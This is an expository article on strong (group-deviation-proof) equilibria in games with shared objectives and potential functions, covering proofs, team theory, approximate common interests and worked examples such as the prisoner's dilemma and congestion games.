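# Shared objectives, potential functions and equilibria that withstand group deviations

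## Nash equilibria, group deviations, shared objectives and potential functions

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. In a strong equilibrium, no group of players of any size can change its choices together so that every member gains. Every strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, because a single player counts as a group, but a Nash equilibrium is often not strong. *Strong price of anarchy* (Andelman, Feldman and Mansour, 2009) notes that most games have no strong equilibrium.

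In a game with a shared objective, all players have the same payoff. In a potential game, payoffs can differ, but when one player moves alone, a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Either property guarantees that a finite game has a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises, but not that every Nash equilibrium is strong. Of the two, only a shared objective guarantees that a strong equilibrium exists.

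### Players, joint choices and deviations

A finite game has players $1, \dots, n$. Each player $i$ picks an action from a finite set $A_i$, and these actions form a joint choice $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. Player $i$'s payoff $u_i(a)$ can depend on everyone's action. The symbol $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except $i$. For a group $S$, $a_S$ stands for the members' actions and $a_{-S}$ for the outsiders'. Papers on traffic and scheduling usually use costs instead of payoffs, which only reverses the inequalities.

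A joint choice $a$ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every alternative action $b_i$,

$$u_i(a) \ge u_i(b_i, a_{-i}).$$

A profitable group deviation from $a$ consists of a non-empty group $S$ and new actions $b_S$ for its members such that, with the outsiders staying put,

$$u_i(b_S, a_{-S}) > u_i(a) \quad \text{for every } i \in S.$$

A joint choice is a strong equilibrium, or "group-deviation-proof", if no group has a profitable deviation from it, meaning a joint move that would make every member of the group better off. One member who would not gain is enough to block a move, even if ninety-nine others would gain a great deal, because the definition does not allow side payments.

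The prisoner's dilemma shows how far apart the two concepts can be. These are the payoffs that Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, use, with the row player's first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| **Row defects** | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Defecting gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. But if both players switch to cooperation together, each player's payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Since the pair can gain by deviating from mutual defection, and a single player can gain by deviating from any of the other three joint choices, the game has no strong equilibrium.

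Robert Aumann introduced the concept in 1959, in *Acceptable Points in General Cooperative n-Person Games* (reprinted by World Scientific in 2025). He wanted a notion of steady state for a game that the same players repeat forever. Aumann (1960), in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information*, restates the main result, which is that the payoffs at strong equilibria of the endlessly repeated game are the payoffs at "acceptable" points of the game played once. A point is acceptable if outsiders can always stop a group from raising the payoffs of all its members. Acceptability therefore lets the outsiders react, whereas a strong equilibrium of a game played once has to withstand group deviations while the outsiders keep their strategies unchanged. Most later work on congestion, scheduling and networks uses this one-shot version.

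All of this assumes that players choose actions without randomising. This makes little difference to the equilibria. Braggion, Gatti and colleagues (2015), in *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies*, proved that the games with a strong equilibrium in which some player randomises form a set of measure zero. The assumption matters more for deviations. A single player never needs to randomise, because some non-randomised action always does at least as well, but a group sometimes does. Andelman and colleagues give a case where a randomised joint move benefits every member on average, although no non-randomised joint move benefits them all.

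A $k$-strong equilibrium is a joint choice from which no group of at most $k$ players has a profitable deviation. Setting $k = 1$ gives Nash equilibrium, and setting $k = n$, the number of players, gives strong equilibrium. Raising $k$ can only remove joint choices from the set of equilibria, because the larger limit still includes all the smaller groups. With 20 players, there are 20 groups to check for $k = 1$, 210 for $k = 2$, and 1,048,575 for $k = 20$.

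### Must every member gain?

The definition above counts a group deviation only if every member strictly gains. A weaker convention also counts deviations in which at least one member gains and no member loses:

$$u_i(b_S, a_{-S}) \ge u_i(a) \quad \text{for every } i \in S, \text{ strictly for at least one.}$$

More deviations now count, so fewer joint choices qualify as equilibria. Van Megen, Facchini and colleagues (1996), in *Strong Nash Equilibria and the Potential Maximizer*, call these equilibria "strictly strong", while *Stability Scores* (2011) and Braggion and colleagues call them "super strong". The names are easy to mix up because the weak convention about deviations yields the stricter equilibrium.

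The choice of convention can decide whether a game has any group-proof state. Andelman, Feldman and Mansour (2006), in an earlier version of *Strong Price of Anarchy*, take two identical machines and three identical jobs, where each job's cost is the number of jobs on its machine. In every Nash equilibrium, two jobs share one machine at a cost of 2 each, and the third has the other machine to itself. This is also a strong equilibrium, because the lone job already has the lowest possible cost and a job that leaves the shared machine would have to share the other one. The weak convention, however, also allows a group to deviate when some members gain and none loses. The two sharing jobs can then form a group in which one moves and still has a cost of 2, while the other's cost drops to 1. Since this is possible in every Nash equilibrium of the game, no strictly strong equilibrium exists.

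The weak convention assumes that players with nothing to gain will move as a favour to others. That seems a lot to assume of strangers, but it may be quite natural among agents with a common owner. "Strong equilibrium" without qualification means the strict convention, in which every player who moves must gain.

Under either convention, losses to players outside the deviating group don't affect whether the deviation counts. In the example, the lone job is such an outsider, and its cost doubles when the other job arrives. A group-proof state is therefore not necessarily fair, or even efficient as measured by total payoff.

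If group members can compensate one another, the natural test of their incentive to deviate is instead whether the group's total payoff rises. Liu and colleagues call an equilibrium "sum-strong" if no group can raise its total payoff by deviating. *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (Kapron and Samieefar, 2024) discusses "resilient" equilibria, which require that no member of a deviating group gains, whatever happens to the rest of the group. Some authors also use "strong" in a sense unrelated to groups, for a state in which any player that moves alone strictly loses.

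### Agents that can move together

Nash equilibrium makes most sense when players cannot coordinate. When they can, Andelman and colleagues argue, a state may not last even if no agent can gain by deviating alone, because several may deviate together. *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023) gives examples that matter to designers of multi-agent systems: platoons of connected vehicles, surveillance drones with short-range radio and cloud computing networks, where agents that exchange messages could also choose their actions jointly.

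Whether a designer wants agents to deviate in groups depends on whether the agents share an objective. If they do, a profitable group deviation is an improvement that the agents had not found by moving alone, and the designer would like more such deviations. When agents have separate interests, a group may gain at the expense of everyone else, so the designer wants a state in which no group has a reason to deviate.

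Designers often settle for protection against deviations by a single agent because it is easier to check than protection against group deviations. The main requirement in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), a study of how agents built on language models form teams, is that no agent prefers to switch teams on its own. One reason for this choice is that the requirement can be verified in polynomial time under the paper's assumptions about the agents' capabilities. It does not protect against several agents leaving together.

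Strong equilibrium may be too demanding. Braggion and colleagues report the common complaint that it presupposes unlimited private communication among the players, which few real settings allow. The usual replies are to cap the group size at some small $k$, or to count only deviations that members of the group would not later break, which is the idea behind coalition-proof equilibrium.

### Shared objectives and potential functions

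In a common-interest game all the payoffs are one function of the joint choice: $u_i(a) = W(a)$ for every player $i$. Ferguson and colleagues write the condition for a $k$-strong equilibrium as

$$W(a) \ge W(b_S, a_{-S}) \quad \text{for every group } S \text{ of at most } k \text{ players and every } b_S.$$

The dispute over conventions disappears here, since a move that raises $W$ benefits every member equally. It benefits the outsiders too.

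Suppose two agents must each choose channel $x$ or channel $y$, with $W = 2$ if both choose $x$, $W = 1$ if both choose $y$, and $W = 0$ if they differ. Both choosing $y$ is a Nash equilibrium, because either agent that switches alone lowers $W$ to 0. It is not a strong Nash equilibrium, because the two can raise $W$ to 2 by switching to $x$ together.

A potential function is a looser kind of common measure. It is a single function $P$ of the joint choice such that, for every player $i$, any two of its actions $a_i$ and $b_i$, and any actions of the others,

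$$u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = P(b_i, a_{-i}) - P(a_i, a_{-i}).$$

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed the general theory of such games in the 1990s. A common-interest game is the simplest case, with $P = W$. Any two potentials for the same game differ only by a constant, as van Megen and colleagues note, so they are highest at the same joint choices, called the potential maximisers. Each potential maximiser is a Nash equilibrium, because a profitable solo move would raise $P$ above its maximum.

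This exact version has two relaxations. With a weighted potential, a player's gain from moving alone equals the change in $P$ times a positive weight fixed for that player. An ordinal potential requires only that $P$ rise exactly when a player who moves alone gains.

The prisoner's dilemma above has an exact potential $P$, which is 0 when both players cooperate, 0.4 when exactly one defects and 0.6 when both defect. If one player defects from mutual cooperation, its payoff rises from 0.6 to 1, and $P$ rises by the same 0.4. If a player switches to defection against a defector, its payoff rises from 0 to 0.2, and $P$ rises by the same 0.2. The potential is therefore highest at mutual defection, the worst joint choice for the pair.

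The part of the payoffs that $P$ leaves out accounts for this. In any game with an exact potential, each payoff splits into two pieces:

$$u_i(a) = P(a) + Q_i(a_{-i}).$$

The second piece, the non-strategic term, depends only on what the other players do. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 0.6 for a player whose opponent cooperates and −0.4 for a player whose opponent defects. No player can change its own non-strategic term, but the members of a group can change one another's.

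### Existence, coincidence and maximisation

People often confuse three questions about these games: whether a strong equilibrium exists, whether every Nash equilibrium is strong, and whether the strong equilibria are the joint choices that maximise the potential.

Ferguson and colleagues prove that with a shared objective, a strong equilibrium always exists, and so does a $k$-strong equilibrium for every $k$. The strong equilibria are exactly the joint choices that maximise $W$, which here is also the potential. But a Nash equilibrium need not be strong, as the example of the two agents stuck on channel $y$ shows.

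With a potential function alone, the answer to all three questions is no. The prisoner's dilemma shows that a strong equilibrium need not exist. Where one does exist, it may not maximize the potential. Van Megen and colleagues give an example in which three players each choose facility $f$ or facility $g$. Each user of $f$ receives 4, 0 or 5 when one, two or three players use it, and each user of $g$ receives 4, 2 or 0. All three players using $f$ is a strong equilibrium, since 5 is the highest payoff in the game, and its potential is 9. The potential reaches its maximum of 10 when one player uses $f$ and two use $g$, for payoffs of 4, 2 and 2. This is a Nash equilibrium but not a strong one, because all three players would gain if they all used $f$.

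The problem in that game arises because a payoff rises again when many players use the same facility. Van Megen and colleagues prove that if extra users never raise a facility's payoff, all its users receive the same amount, and every player can choose any facility, then the Nash equilibria, the strong equilibria and the potential maximisers are the same joint choices. If some facilities are open only to some players but the other two conditions hold, every Nash equilibrium is still strong, but not all of them maximise the potential.

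## What a shared objective guarantees

The proof that the strong equilibria of a finite common-interest game are exactly the joint choices that maximise $W$ is short.

Let $a^*$ maximise $W$. Such a joint choice exists because a finite game has finitely many joint choices. A group can gain by deviating from $a^*$ only if the deviation raises $W$, which is impossible, so $a^*$ is a strong equilibrium. Now take a joint choice $a$ that does not maximise $W$, so that $W(b) > W(a)$ for some joint choice $b$. If all the players whose actions differ between $a$ and $b$ switch to their actions in $b$, $W$ rises and each of them gains, so $a$ is not a strong equilibrium.

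In *Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2023) use the first half of this argument for $k$-strong equilibria, and add that an equilibrium exists whichever groups can form. For example, if only neighbours in a communication network can coordinate, a maximiser of $W$ withstands deviations by any group of neighbours. The second half of the argument does not apply when only some groups can form, because the players who would have to move from $a$ to $b$ may be unable to coordinate.

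The strict and weak conventions about group moves are equivalent here, because all players share any change in $W$. A group also cannot gain by leaving $a^*$ for a joint action chosen at random, because its members' expected payoff would be an average of values of $W$, and an average cannot exceed the highest value.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, credit the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner with the observation that a global optimum is a Nash equilibrium. But searching for the optimum takes time proportional to the size of the payoff table, which grows exponentially with the number of players. Agents that improve $W$ one step at a time may stop at a worse outcome.

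### Nash equilibria as local maxima

Here, the distance between two joint choices is the number of players whose actions differ. A Nash equilibrium is a joint choice with the highest $W$ within distance 1 of it, and a $k$-strong equilibrium has the highest $W$ within distance $k$. Ferguson and colleagues illustrate this with three agents whose joint choices form a cube of cells. A Nash equilibrium is the best cell on the three lines that run through it parallel to the edges. A 2-strong equilibrium is the best cell on the three planes through it parallel to the faces, and a 3-strong equilibrium is the best cell in the whole cube.

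In larger games the lines contain only a small fraction of the joint choices. Ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 joint choices. A Nash equilibrium has to be the best of only 21 of them, including itself, and a 2-strong equilibrium the best of 201. Raising $k$ to 5 brings the number to 12,585, about a fifth of the total. Even $k = 9$ leaves out the 1,024 joint choices in which all ten agents depart from their equilibrium actions.

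Suppose two agents each choose $A$ or $B$, with these values of $W$:

| | **Second agent: A** | **Second agent: B** |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent: A** | 10 | 0 |
| **First agent: B** | 0 | 6 |

As with the two channels earlier, both $(A,A)$ and $(B,B)$ are Nash equilibria, but only $(A,A)$ is strong.

There is also an equilibrium in which both agents randomise. If one agent picks $A$ with probability $p$, the other expects $10p$ from $A$ and $6(1-p)$ from $B$. These are equal at $p = 0.375$, so when both agents use that probability, neither can do better alone. The expected value of $W$ is only 3.75, because the agents mismatch 47% of the time. If both raise the probability of $A$ by a small amount $t$, or both lower it by $t$, the expected value rises to $3.75 + 16t^2$, so this equilibrium is not a local maximum of the expected value.

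Now suppose three agents choose, with $W = 10$ if all pick $A$, $W = 6$ if all pick $B$, and $W = 0$ otherwise. Starting from all-$B$, $W$ falls to 0 if one or two agents switch to $A$, but rises to 10 if all three do. All-$B$ is therefore 2-strong but not strong. With four agents and the same rule, two agents on $A$ and two on $B$ form a Nash equilibrium with $W = 0$, because a pair can make all four choices match but a single agent can't.

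The loss can be arbitrarily large. If there are $n$ agents and all-$B$ has a value of 0.01 instead of 6, all-$B$ still withstands every group of up to $n - 1$ agents, but it yields a thousandth of the best welfare. Guarantees for $k < n$ must therefore depend on the structure of $W$. For example, in covering problems, where a resource counts in full once at least one agent uses it, every Nash equilibrium reaches at least half of the best welfare.

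An equilibrium that is not strong can also fall only slightly short of the best outcome. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that each choose among actions $a$, $b$ and $c$. They receive 1 if all choose $a$, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses $b$ and the other nine choose $c$, and 0 otherwise. All-$a$ is not strong, but all ten robots would have to switch at once to improve on it, and they would gain very little. A designer who cares about $W$ would probably accept all-$a$.

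Identical agents that run the same policy can miss the best outcome even when they share an objective. In another of Emmons and colleagues' examples, two self-driving taxis serve one group of people going home and another going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis take different trips and 1 if they take the same one. If both must follow the same rule, their best option is for each to toss a coin, which gives an expected payoff of 1.5. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because the other's coin toss makes both trips equally good. If they could agree on who goes where, the payoff would be 2.

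Emmons and colleagues prove that this holds generally in common-interest games. If no small change to a strategy shared by interchangeable agents raises the expected payoff, the agents are at a Nash equilibrium. If one agent could gain by switching to some action, all the agents could shift a small probability $\delta$ to that action. The chance that exactly one of them switches is then of order $\delta$, and the chance that several do is of order $\delta^2$. For small enough $\delta$, the expected gain from one agent switching outweighs any expected loss from several switching at once, so the shared strategy was not a local optimum.

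This result means that retraining one agent at a time cannot raise the payoff, so the optimum is stable but harder to improve. Emmons and colleagues also show that, outside degenerate cases, such an optimum withstands small joint changes only if it involves no randomising. They generated random games with two to five players and two to five actions. Depending on the size of the game, the best symmetric solution they found was randomised in 36% to 60% of cases, so agents could improve on it by changing together.

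### When every Nash equilibrium is optimal

Poor equilibria arise because the value of one agent's action depends on what the others do. Without that dependence they disappear. If

$$W(a) = w_1(a_1) + \dots + w_n(a_n),$$

each player at a Nash equilibrium maximises its own term, so the sum is as large as it can be. A product of positive factors, one per agent, works equally well. An example is the probability that a chain of independent components all function, when each agent maintains one component.

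Agents can also interact freely, provided that $W$ is smooth and has no separate peaks. Let each player choose from a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, such as an interval. Let $W$ be differentiable and concave, meaning that on the line between any two joint choices it never drops below the straight-line interpolation of its values at the ends. At a Nash equilibrium $a$, no player can raise $W$ by moving its own action a little towards any alternative $b_i$. With $\nabla_i W$ for the derivatives of $W$ with respect to player $i$'s action, this means

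$$\nabla_i W(a) \cdot (b_i - a_i) \le 0 \quad \text{for every player } i.$$

Adding these inequalities over all players gives $\nabla W(a) \cdot (b - a) \le 0$ for every joint choice $b$. A concave function lies below its tangents, so

$$W(b) \le W(a) + \nabla W(a) \cdot (b - a) \le W(a).$$

Hence $a$ maximises $W$, and every Nash equilibrium is strong. Abraham Neyman published a version for games with a potential in 1997. *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (2026) applies it to a game with a smooth convex cost potential, and concludes that the Nash equilibria are exactly the minima of that potential. They also form a convex set, so any point between two equilibria is another equilibrium. This rules out cases like $(A,A)$ and $(B,B)$, where the points between two equilibria are worse.

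$W$ must be concave in all the actions jointly, not just in each agent's own action. For example, suppose $W = xy$, where one agent chooses $x$ and the other $y$, both between 0 and 1. At $(0,0)$ neither agent can raise $W$ alone, but together they can raise it to 1. The randomised equilibrium of the $A$ and $B$ game arises for the same reason, because expected $W$ is smooth in the agents' probabilities and linear in each one separately, but not jointly concave.

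The players must also be able to choose independently of one another. Suppose $W = x + 2y$, with the additional limit $x + y \le 1$. At $x = 1$, $y = 0$, the second agent cannot increase $y$, and the first would only lower $W$ by reducing $x$. They are stuck at $W = 1$, although $x = 0$, $y = 1$ would give $W = 2$. A price on the shared resource solves this. If the agents are charged 2 per unit used, each unit of $x$ adds only 1 to $W$ and costs 2, so the first agent chooses $x = 0$. The second agent is then indifferent between all values of $y$ from 0 to 1, and the optimum is $y = 1$, which uses up the resource.

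*Team Problems and Stochastic Programming* (Evstigneev, Vanaei and Zhitlukhin, 2025) proves that such prices exist in a broad class of concave problems, in which constraints can link an agent's choice to earlier agents' choices. The method also puts prices on information, because it treats an agent's inability to respond to what it has not observed as another constraint.

Smoothness is the easiest assumption to overlook. Let $W = \min(x, y)$ on the unit square, as when a job is only as good as its weaker half. This function is concave, but $(0,0)$ is a Nash equilibrium because the minimum stays at 0 if only one agent raises its effort. In fact, every point with $x = y$ is a Nash equilibrium, and the value of $W$ at these points ranges from 0 to 1. The proof fails because $W$ has a kink along this diagonal, where the gain from both agents raising their effort together is not the sum of the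 gains from each raising it alone.

*Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) studies potentials that consist of a collective term plus a separate term for each agent. If the collective term is differentiable, every Nash equilibrium maximises the potential, even if the agents' separate terms are not differentiable. If the collective term is not differentiable, some equilibria may not maximise the potential.

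Rounding off the kink in $\min(x,y)$ removes the bad equilibria, but perhaps only on paper. Replace it with the smooth function

$$W_s(x,y) = -\tfrac{1}{s}\ln\left(e^{-sx} + e^{-sy}\right),$$

which approaches $\min(x,y)$ as $s$ grows. Each agent now always gains something from more effort, so $(1,1)$ is the only Nash equilibrium. But at $(0,0)$ a lone agent can gain at most $(\ln 2)/s$. For $s = 100$ that is 0.007, while the two agents together could gain 1. Agents that ignore small improvements would stay where they are.

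### Teams whose members have different information

The concave case comes from team theory, the study of organisations whose members have the same goal but make different decisions on different information. Radner and Marschak circulated *Team Decision Problems* as a discussion paper in 1955, and Radner published an article of the same name in the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics* in 1962. Each member of a team chooses a decision rule, which assigns an action to everything the member might observe. A set of rules is "person-by-person optimal" if no member can improve the team's expected payoff by changing only its own rule. It is "team-optimal" if no other set of rules gives the team a higher expected payoff.

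*Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures* (Ui, 2008) describes Radner's team as a common-interest game with private information, and a person-by-person optimum as a Nash equilibrium of that game. Radner proved that rules satisfying the first-order conditions are team-optimal if the payoff is concave and differentiable in the actions for almost every state of the world, the best expected payoff is finite, and the expected payoff remains finite under small changes to the rules. The last condition is hard to check, and in 1982 Krainak and colleagues found a replacement that is sometimes easier.

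As an example, suppose two branches of a firm choose outputs $a_1$ and $a_2$ before they know demand $\theta$, with

$$W = 2\theta(a_1 + a_2) - a_1^2 - a_2^2 - a_1 a_2.$$

Each branch observes $\theta$ plus its own error, and $\theta$ and both errors are independent standard normal variables. A branch that observes $y$ expects both $\theta$ and the other branch's observation to be $y/2$. If the other branch sets its output to 0.4 times its observation, the best reply is to do the same, so this is an equilibrium. It is team-optimal because $W$ is concave, and it yields an expected payoff of 0.8.

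No joint change of rules can raise the expected payoff above 0.8, but if the branches told each other what they had observed, the best expected payoff would be about 0.89. A team optimum therefore withstands groups that agree on new rules in advance, but not groups that also pool their information. Ui notes that more information is always favourable when the goal is common, but can be unfavourable when goals differ.

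Radner's theorem covers "static" teams, in which nobody's action affects what another member observes. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) extends it to decisions over time, where actions affect later observations. The paper rewrites the problem under reference probabilities for which observations no longer depend on actions. If the rewritten cost is convex, person-by-person stationary rules are globally optimal. This condition is demanding because rewriting multiplies the cost by a likelihood factor, and the product may not be convex even if the original cost is.

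The guarantee is also weaker for very large teams. Sanjari and Yüksel (2018), in *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams*, point out that when infinitely many members care about an average, changes by finitely many of them do not affect it, so person-by-person optimality guarantees very little. They instead find optimal rules for finite teams and give conditions under which these converge to an optimum for the infinite team.

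Finite teams have an approximate version of the problem. Let $n$ agents choose numbers $x_i$ between 0 and 1, with

$$W = -\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i (1 - x_i)^2.$$

This is smooth and concave, and the only Nash equilibrium has every $x_i = 1$. But if all the agents are at 0, one agent can raise $W$ by only $1/n$, while all of them together can raise it by 1. So with a thousand agents, a state within 0.001 of being a Nash equilibrium can be about as bad as possible.

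### When interests are only nearly the same

Exact agreement on payoffs is usually an idealisation. One setting that Emmons and colleagues list is the assistance game, which assumes that a robot's payoff is exactly the human's, even though the robot has to learn what that payoff is. If the robot learns it slightly wrong, it acts on a slightly different payoff.

Suppose each player's payoff is within $e$ of a common function $W$, so that $|u_i(a) - W(a)| \le e$ for every player and every joint choice. Let $a^*$ maximise $W$, and let any group move, which takes the players to $b$. Then for every player $i$,

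$$u_i(b) \le W(b) + e \le W(a^*) + e \le u_i(a^*) + 2e.$$

So if a group leaves $a^*$, none of its members can gain more than $2e$. If moving itself lowers each player's payoff by at least $2e$, $a^*$ is a strong equilibrium. If the players find only a joint choice whose $W$ is within $d$ of the maximum, the same steps give a bound of $2e + d$.

The factor of 2 is the best possible in general. If $W$ is the same at $a^*$ and $b$, a player whose payoff is $e$ below $W$ at $a^*$ and $e$ above $W$ at $b$ gains exactly $2e$ from the move from $a^*$ to $b$.

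A small $e$ does not guarantee an exact strong equilibrium, however. If we divide every payoff in the previous section's prisoner's dilemma, where payoffs lie between 0 and 1, by 100 and then add 10, every payoff lies between 10 and 10.01. With $W$ as the average of the two players' payoffs, $e$ is only 0.005. The game still has no strong equilibrium, because rescaling payoffs does not change who gains from a move. Mutual cooperation maximises $W$, and a player who defects from it gains only 0.004. In the original game $e$ is 0.5, so the bound of $2e$ equals the whole range of payoffs and is useless.

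If $W(a^*)$ exceeds $W$ at every other joint choice by more than $2e$, every player strictly prefers $a^*$ to everything else, so $a^*$ is an exact strong equilibrium and the only one. In the two-agent game with values 10, 6 and 0, $(A,A)$ leads by 4, so it remains the only strong equilibrium for any $e$ below 2. Unfortunately, the worse outcome $(B,B)$ also remains a Nash equilibrium for any $e$ up to 3, because an agent that deviates from it alone lowers $W$ from 6 to 0.

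Emmons and colleagues have a comparable result for their symmetric local optima. If payoffs agree to within $e$, no player can gain more than a game-dependent constant times $e$ by deviating alone. The result does not require a global maximum, but it does not cover deviations by groups.

Some authors measure approximate strength by ratios instead of differences. *Approximate Equilibrium and Incentivizing Social Coordination* (2014) gives a method for finding, in a class of coordination games, a state from which no group can move so that every member more than doubles its payoff. When payoffs at $a^*$ are at least 10 and $e = 0.5$, the $2e$ bound limits any gain to 1, or at most 10%.

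### When agents share only a ranking

The opening proof uses only comparisons between values of $W$, not sums or averages, so it still works if all players rank the joint choices in the same order, including ties, even if they disagree about how much better one choice is than another. The strong equilibria are then the joint choices at the top of the ranking, $k$-strong equilibria exist for every $k$, and the strict and weak conventions agree as long as nobody randomises. The $2e$ bound has no counterpart because a ranking doesn't measure the size of the differences between choices.

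Players who rank outcomes the same way can still disagree about gambles over them. Suppose one agent values $(A,A)$, $(B,B)$ and a mismatch at 10, 6 and 0, and the other values them at 10, 9 and 0. A gamble with a 70% chance of $(A,A)$ and a 30% chance of a mismatch is worth 7 to both, so the first agent prefers it to $(B,B)$ and the second does not. If the chance of $(A,A)$ rises to 90%, the second agent is indifferent, and the gamble counts as a profitable group move under the weak convention but not under the strict one. No gamble can improve on the top-ranked outcome for either agent, since neither likes any other outcome better.

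Even less agreement is enough for a strong equilibrium to exist. If all the players strictly prefer the same joint choice to every other, it is the only strong equilibrium, however they rank the rest. If they also rank the other joint choices the same way, every profitable move, by one player or by a group, leads to a joint choice that all the players prefer. A series of such moves can never return to an earlier joint choice, so in a finite game it has to end.

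## What a potential function guarantees

Robert Rosenthal used a potential function in 1973 to prove that resource-sharing games always have a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises. Monderer and Shapley published their general theory of potential functions in *Potential Games* (1996).

When one player changes action and the others keep theirs, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as $P$. A joint choice is therefore a Nash equilibrium exactly when no player can raise $P$ by changing only their own action. So every maximiser of $P$ is a Nash equilibrium. A potential game also has the same Nash equilibria as the common-interest game in which every player's payoff is $P$.

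Players who keep making profitable moves one at a time also end up at a Nash equilibrium. Each move raises $P$, so in a finite game the moves must end. Monderer and Shapley also proved a converse to Rosenthal's result, showing that one can rewrite any finite game with an exact potential as a game of sharing resources (recounted in Sbabou, Smaoui and Ziad, 2011, *A formula for Nash equilibria in monotone singleton congestion games*).

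One test for a potential is to have players change their actions one at a time until they are back where they started. If the game has a potential $P$, it returns to its initial value, so the movers' gains and losses must sum to zero. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if their coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The losing player can always gain 2 by turning over their coin, and four such moves lead back to the start. The gains sum to 8, so the game has no potential.

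Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, split every finite game into a potential part, a "harmonic" part made up of cycles like this one, and a non-strategic part. Potential games are those without a harmonic part. For two players with $h$ actions each, potential games form a space of dimension $h^2 + 2h - 1$, while common-interest games have dimension $h^2$. With ten actions each, potential games have 119 dimensions and common-interest games have 100, out of 200 for all games. The extra $2h - 1$ dimensions come entirely from the non-strategic terms, which are what allow a group deviation to be profitable when $P$ falls.

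### What the potential leaves out

Rearranging the definition of a potential gives

$$u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) - P(b_i, a_{-i}) = u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - P(a_i, a_{-i}).$$

The difference between player $i$'s payoff and $P$ therefore depends only on the other players' actions, which gives the decomposition from the first section, $u_i(a) = P(a) + Q_i(a_{-i})$.

Now let a group move, taking the players from $a$ to $b$. Each member's gain is

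$$u_i(b) - u_i(a) = [P(b) - P(a)] + [Q_i(b_{-i}) - Q_i(a_{-i})].$$

When a group deviates, $P$ changes by the same amount for every member. The non-strategic term $Q_i$ does not change if $i$ moves alone, but it can change by any amount if others move too. If $P$ falls by $d$, every member still gains if each member's $Q_i$ rises by more than $d$. In a common-interest game each $Q_i$ is constant, so no member can gain when $P$ falls.

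If each player $i$ has payoff $P(a) + Q_i(a_{-i})$, the game has potential $P$ whatever the functions $Q_i$ are, so no property of $P$ alone can show that a Nash equilibrium withstands deviations by even a pair of players. For any Nash equilibrium and any two players who each have another action available, we can make each one's $Q_i$ large enough when the other uses its alternative action that both gain by switching together. This changes their payoffs but not $P$.

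If no non-strategic term $Q_i$ varies by more than $r$, no member of a group that leaves a potential maximiser can gain more than $r$, because $P$ cannot rise. This restates the $2e$ bound from the previous section, with $e = r/2$. If $P$ is also at least $r$ lower at every other joint choice, the maximiser is a strong equilibrium.

### Two drivers and two roads

A very small example comes from Holzman and Monderer (2014), in *Strong equilibrium in network congestion games*. Two drivers travel between the same two places and choose road $a$ or road $b$. Road $a$ costs 0 for a single user and 2 each for two users. Road $b$ costs 3 for a single user and 1 each for two. These are the costs, with the first driver's first:

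| | **Second driver: a** | **Second driver: b** |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver: a** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First driver: b** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Road $a$ has a lower cost for each driver whatever the other does, so $(a,a)$ is the only Nash equilibrium. If both drivers move to $b$, each one's cost falls from 2 to 1, so $(a,a)$ is not a strong equilibrium. Since every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, the game has no strong equilibrium.

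Rosenthal's potential adds up the costs that each road's users would face if they joined it one at a time. It equals $0 + 2 = 2$ at $(a,a)$, $0 + 3 = 3$ when the drivers take different roads, and $3 + 1 = 4$ at $(b,b)$. Lower values are better because they represent costs. The joint move from $(a,a)$ to $(b,b)$ benefits both drivers but takes the potential from its best value to its worst.

If the drivers move one after the other, the first to leave $a$ raises its own cost from 2 to 3, and the second raises its own cost from 0 to 1. The potential adds up these changes to the mover's own cost, so it rises by 2. It leaves out how each move affects the other driver. The first departure cuts the remaining driver's cost from 2 to 0, and the second cuts the first driver's cost from 3 to 1. Each driver's cost rises by 1 because of its own move and falls by 2 because of the other's.

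Adding a second user raises the cost of road $a$ but lowers the cost of road $b$. Holzman and Monderer conclude that strong equilibria can be guaranteed in general only if adding users moves all the costs in the same direction.

### The same Nash equilibrium with different non-strategic terms

Suppose an authority charges each driver 3 whenever the *other* driver takes $b$. Neither driver can affect its own charge, so the incentives to deviate alone don't change. Both drivers now pay 2 at $(a,a)$, 3 if they choose differently and 4 at $(b,b)$. They therefore have a common interest, and $(a,a)$ is a strong equilibrium.

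Candogan and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If a finite game has Nash equilibria in which no player randomises, changing only the non-strategic terms can make these equilibria exactly the Pareto-optimal joint choices, meaning those from which no change benefits one player without harming another. One way is to subtract from each player's payoff the most that player could earn given the others' choices. Every payoff is then zero at these equilibria, and no payoff is positive anywhere. No group can gain by leaving such an equilibrium, so each one is strong.

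The subtraction is useful only to someone who sets the payoffs, such as the designer of artificial agents. In the two-road example, it gives each driver a cost of 0 at $(a,a)$ and 1 at $(b,b)$. But if the original costs were travel times, the drivers still spend twice as long on the road at $(a,a)$ as at $(b,b)$.

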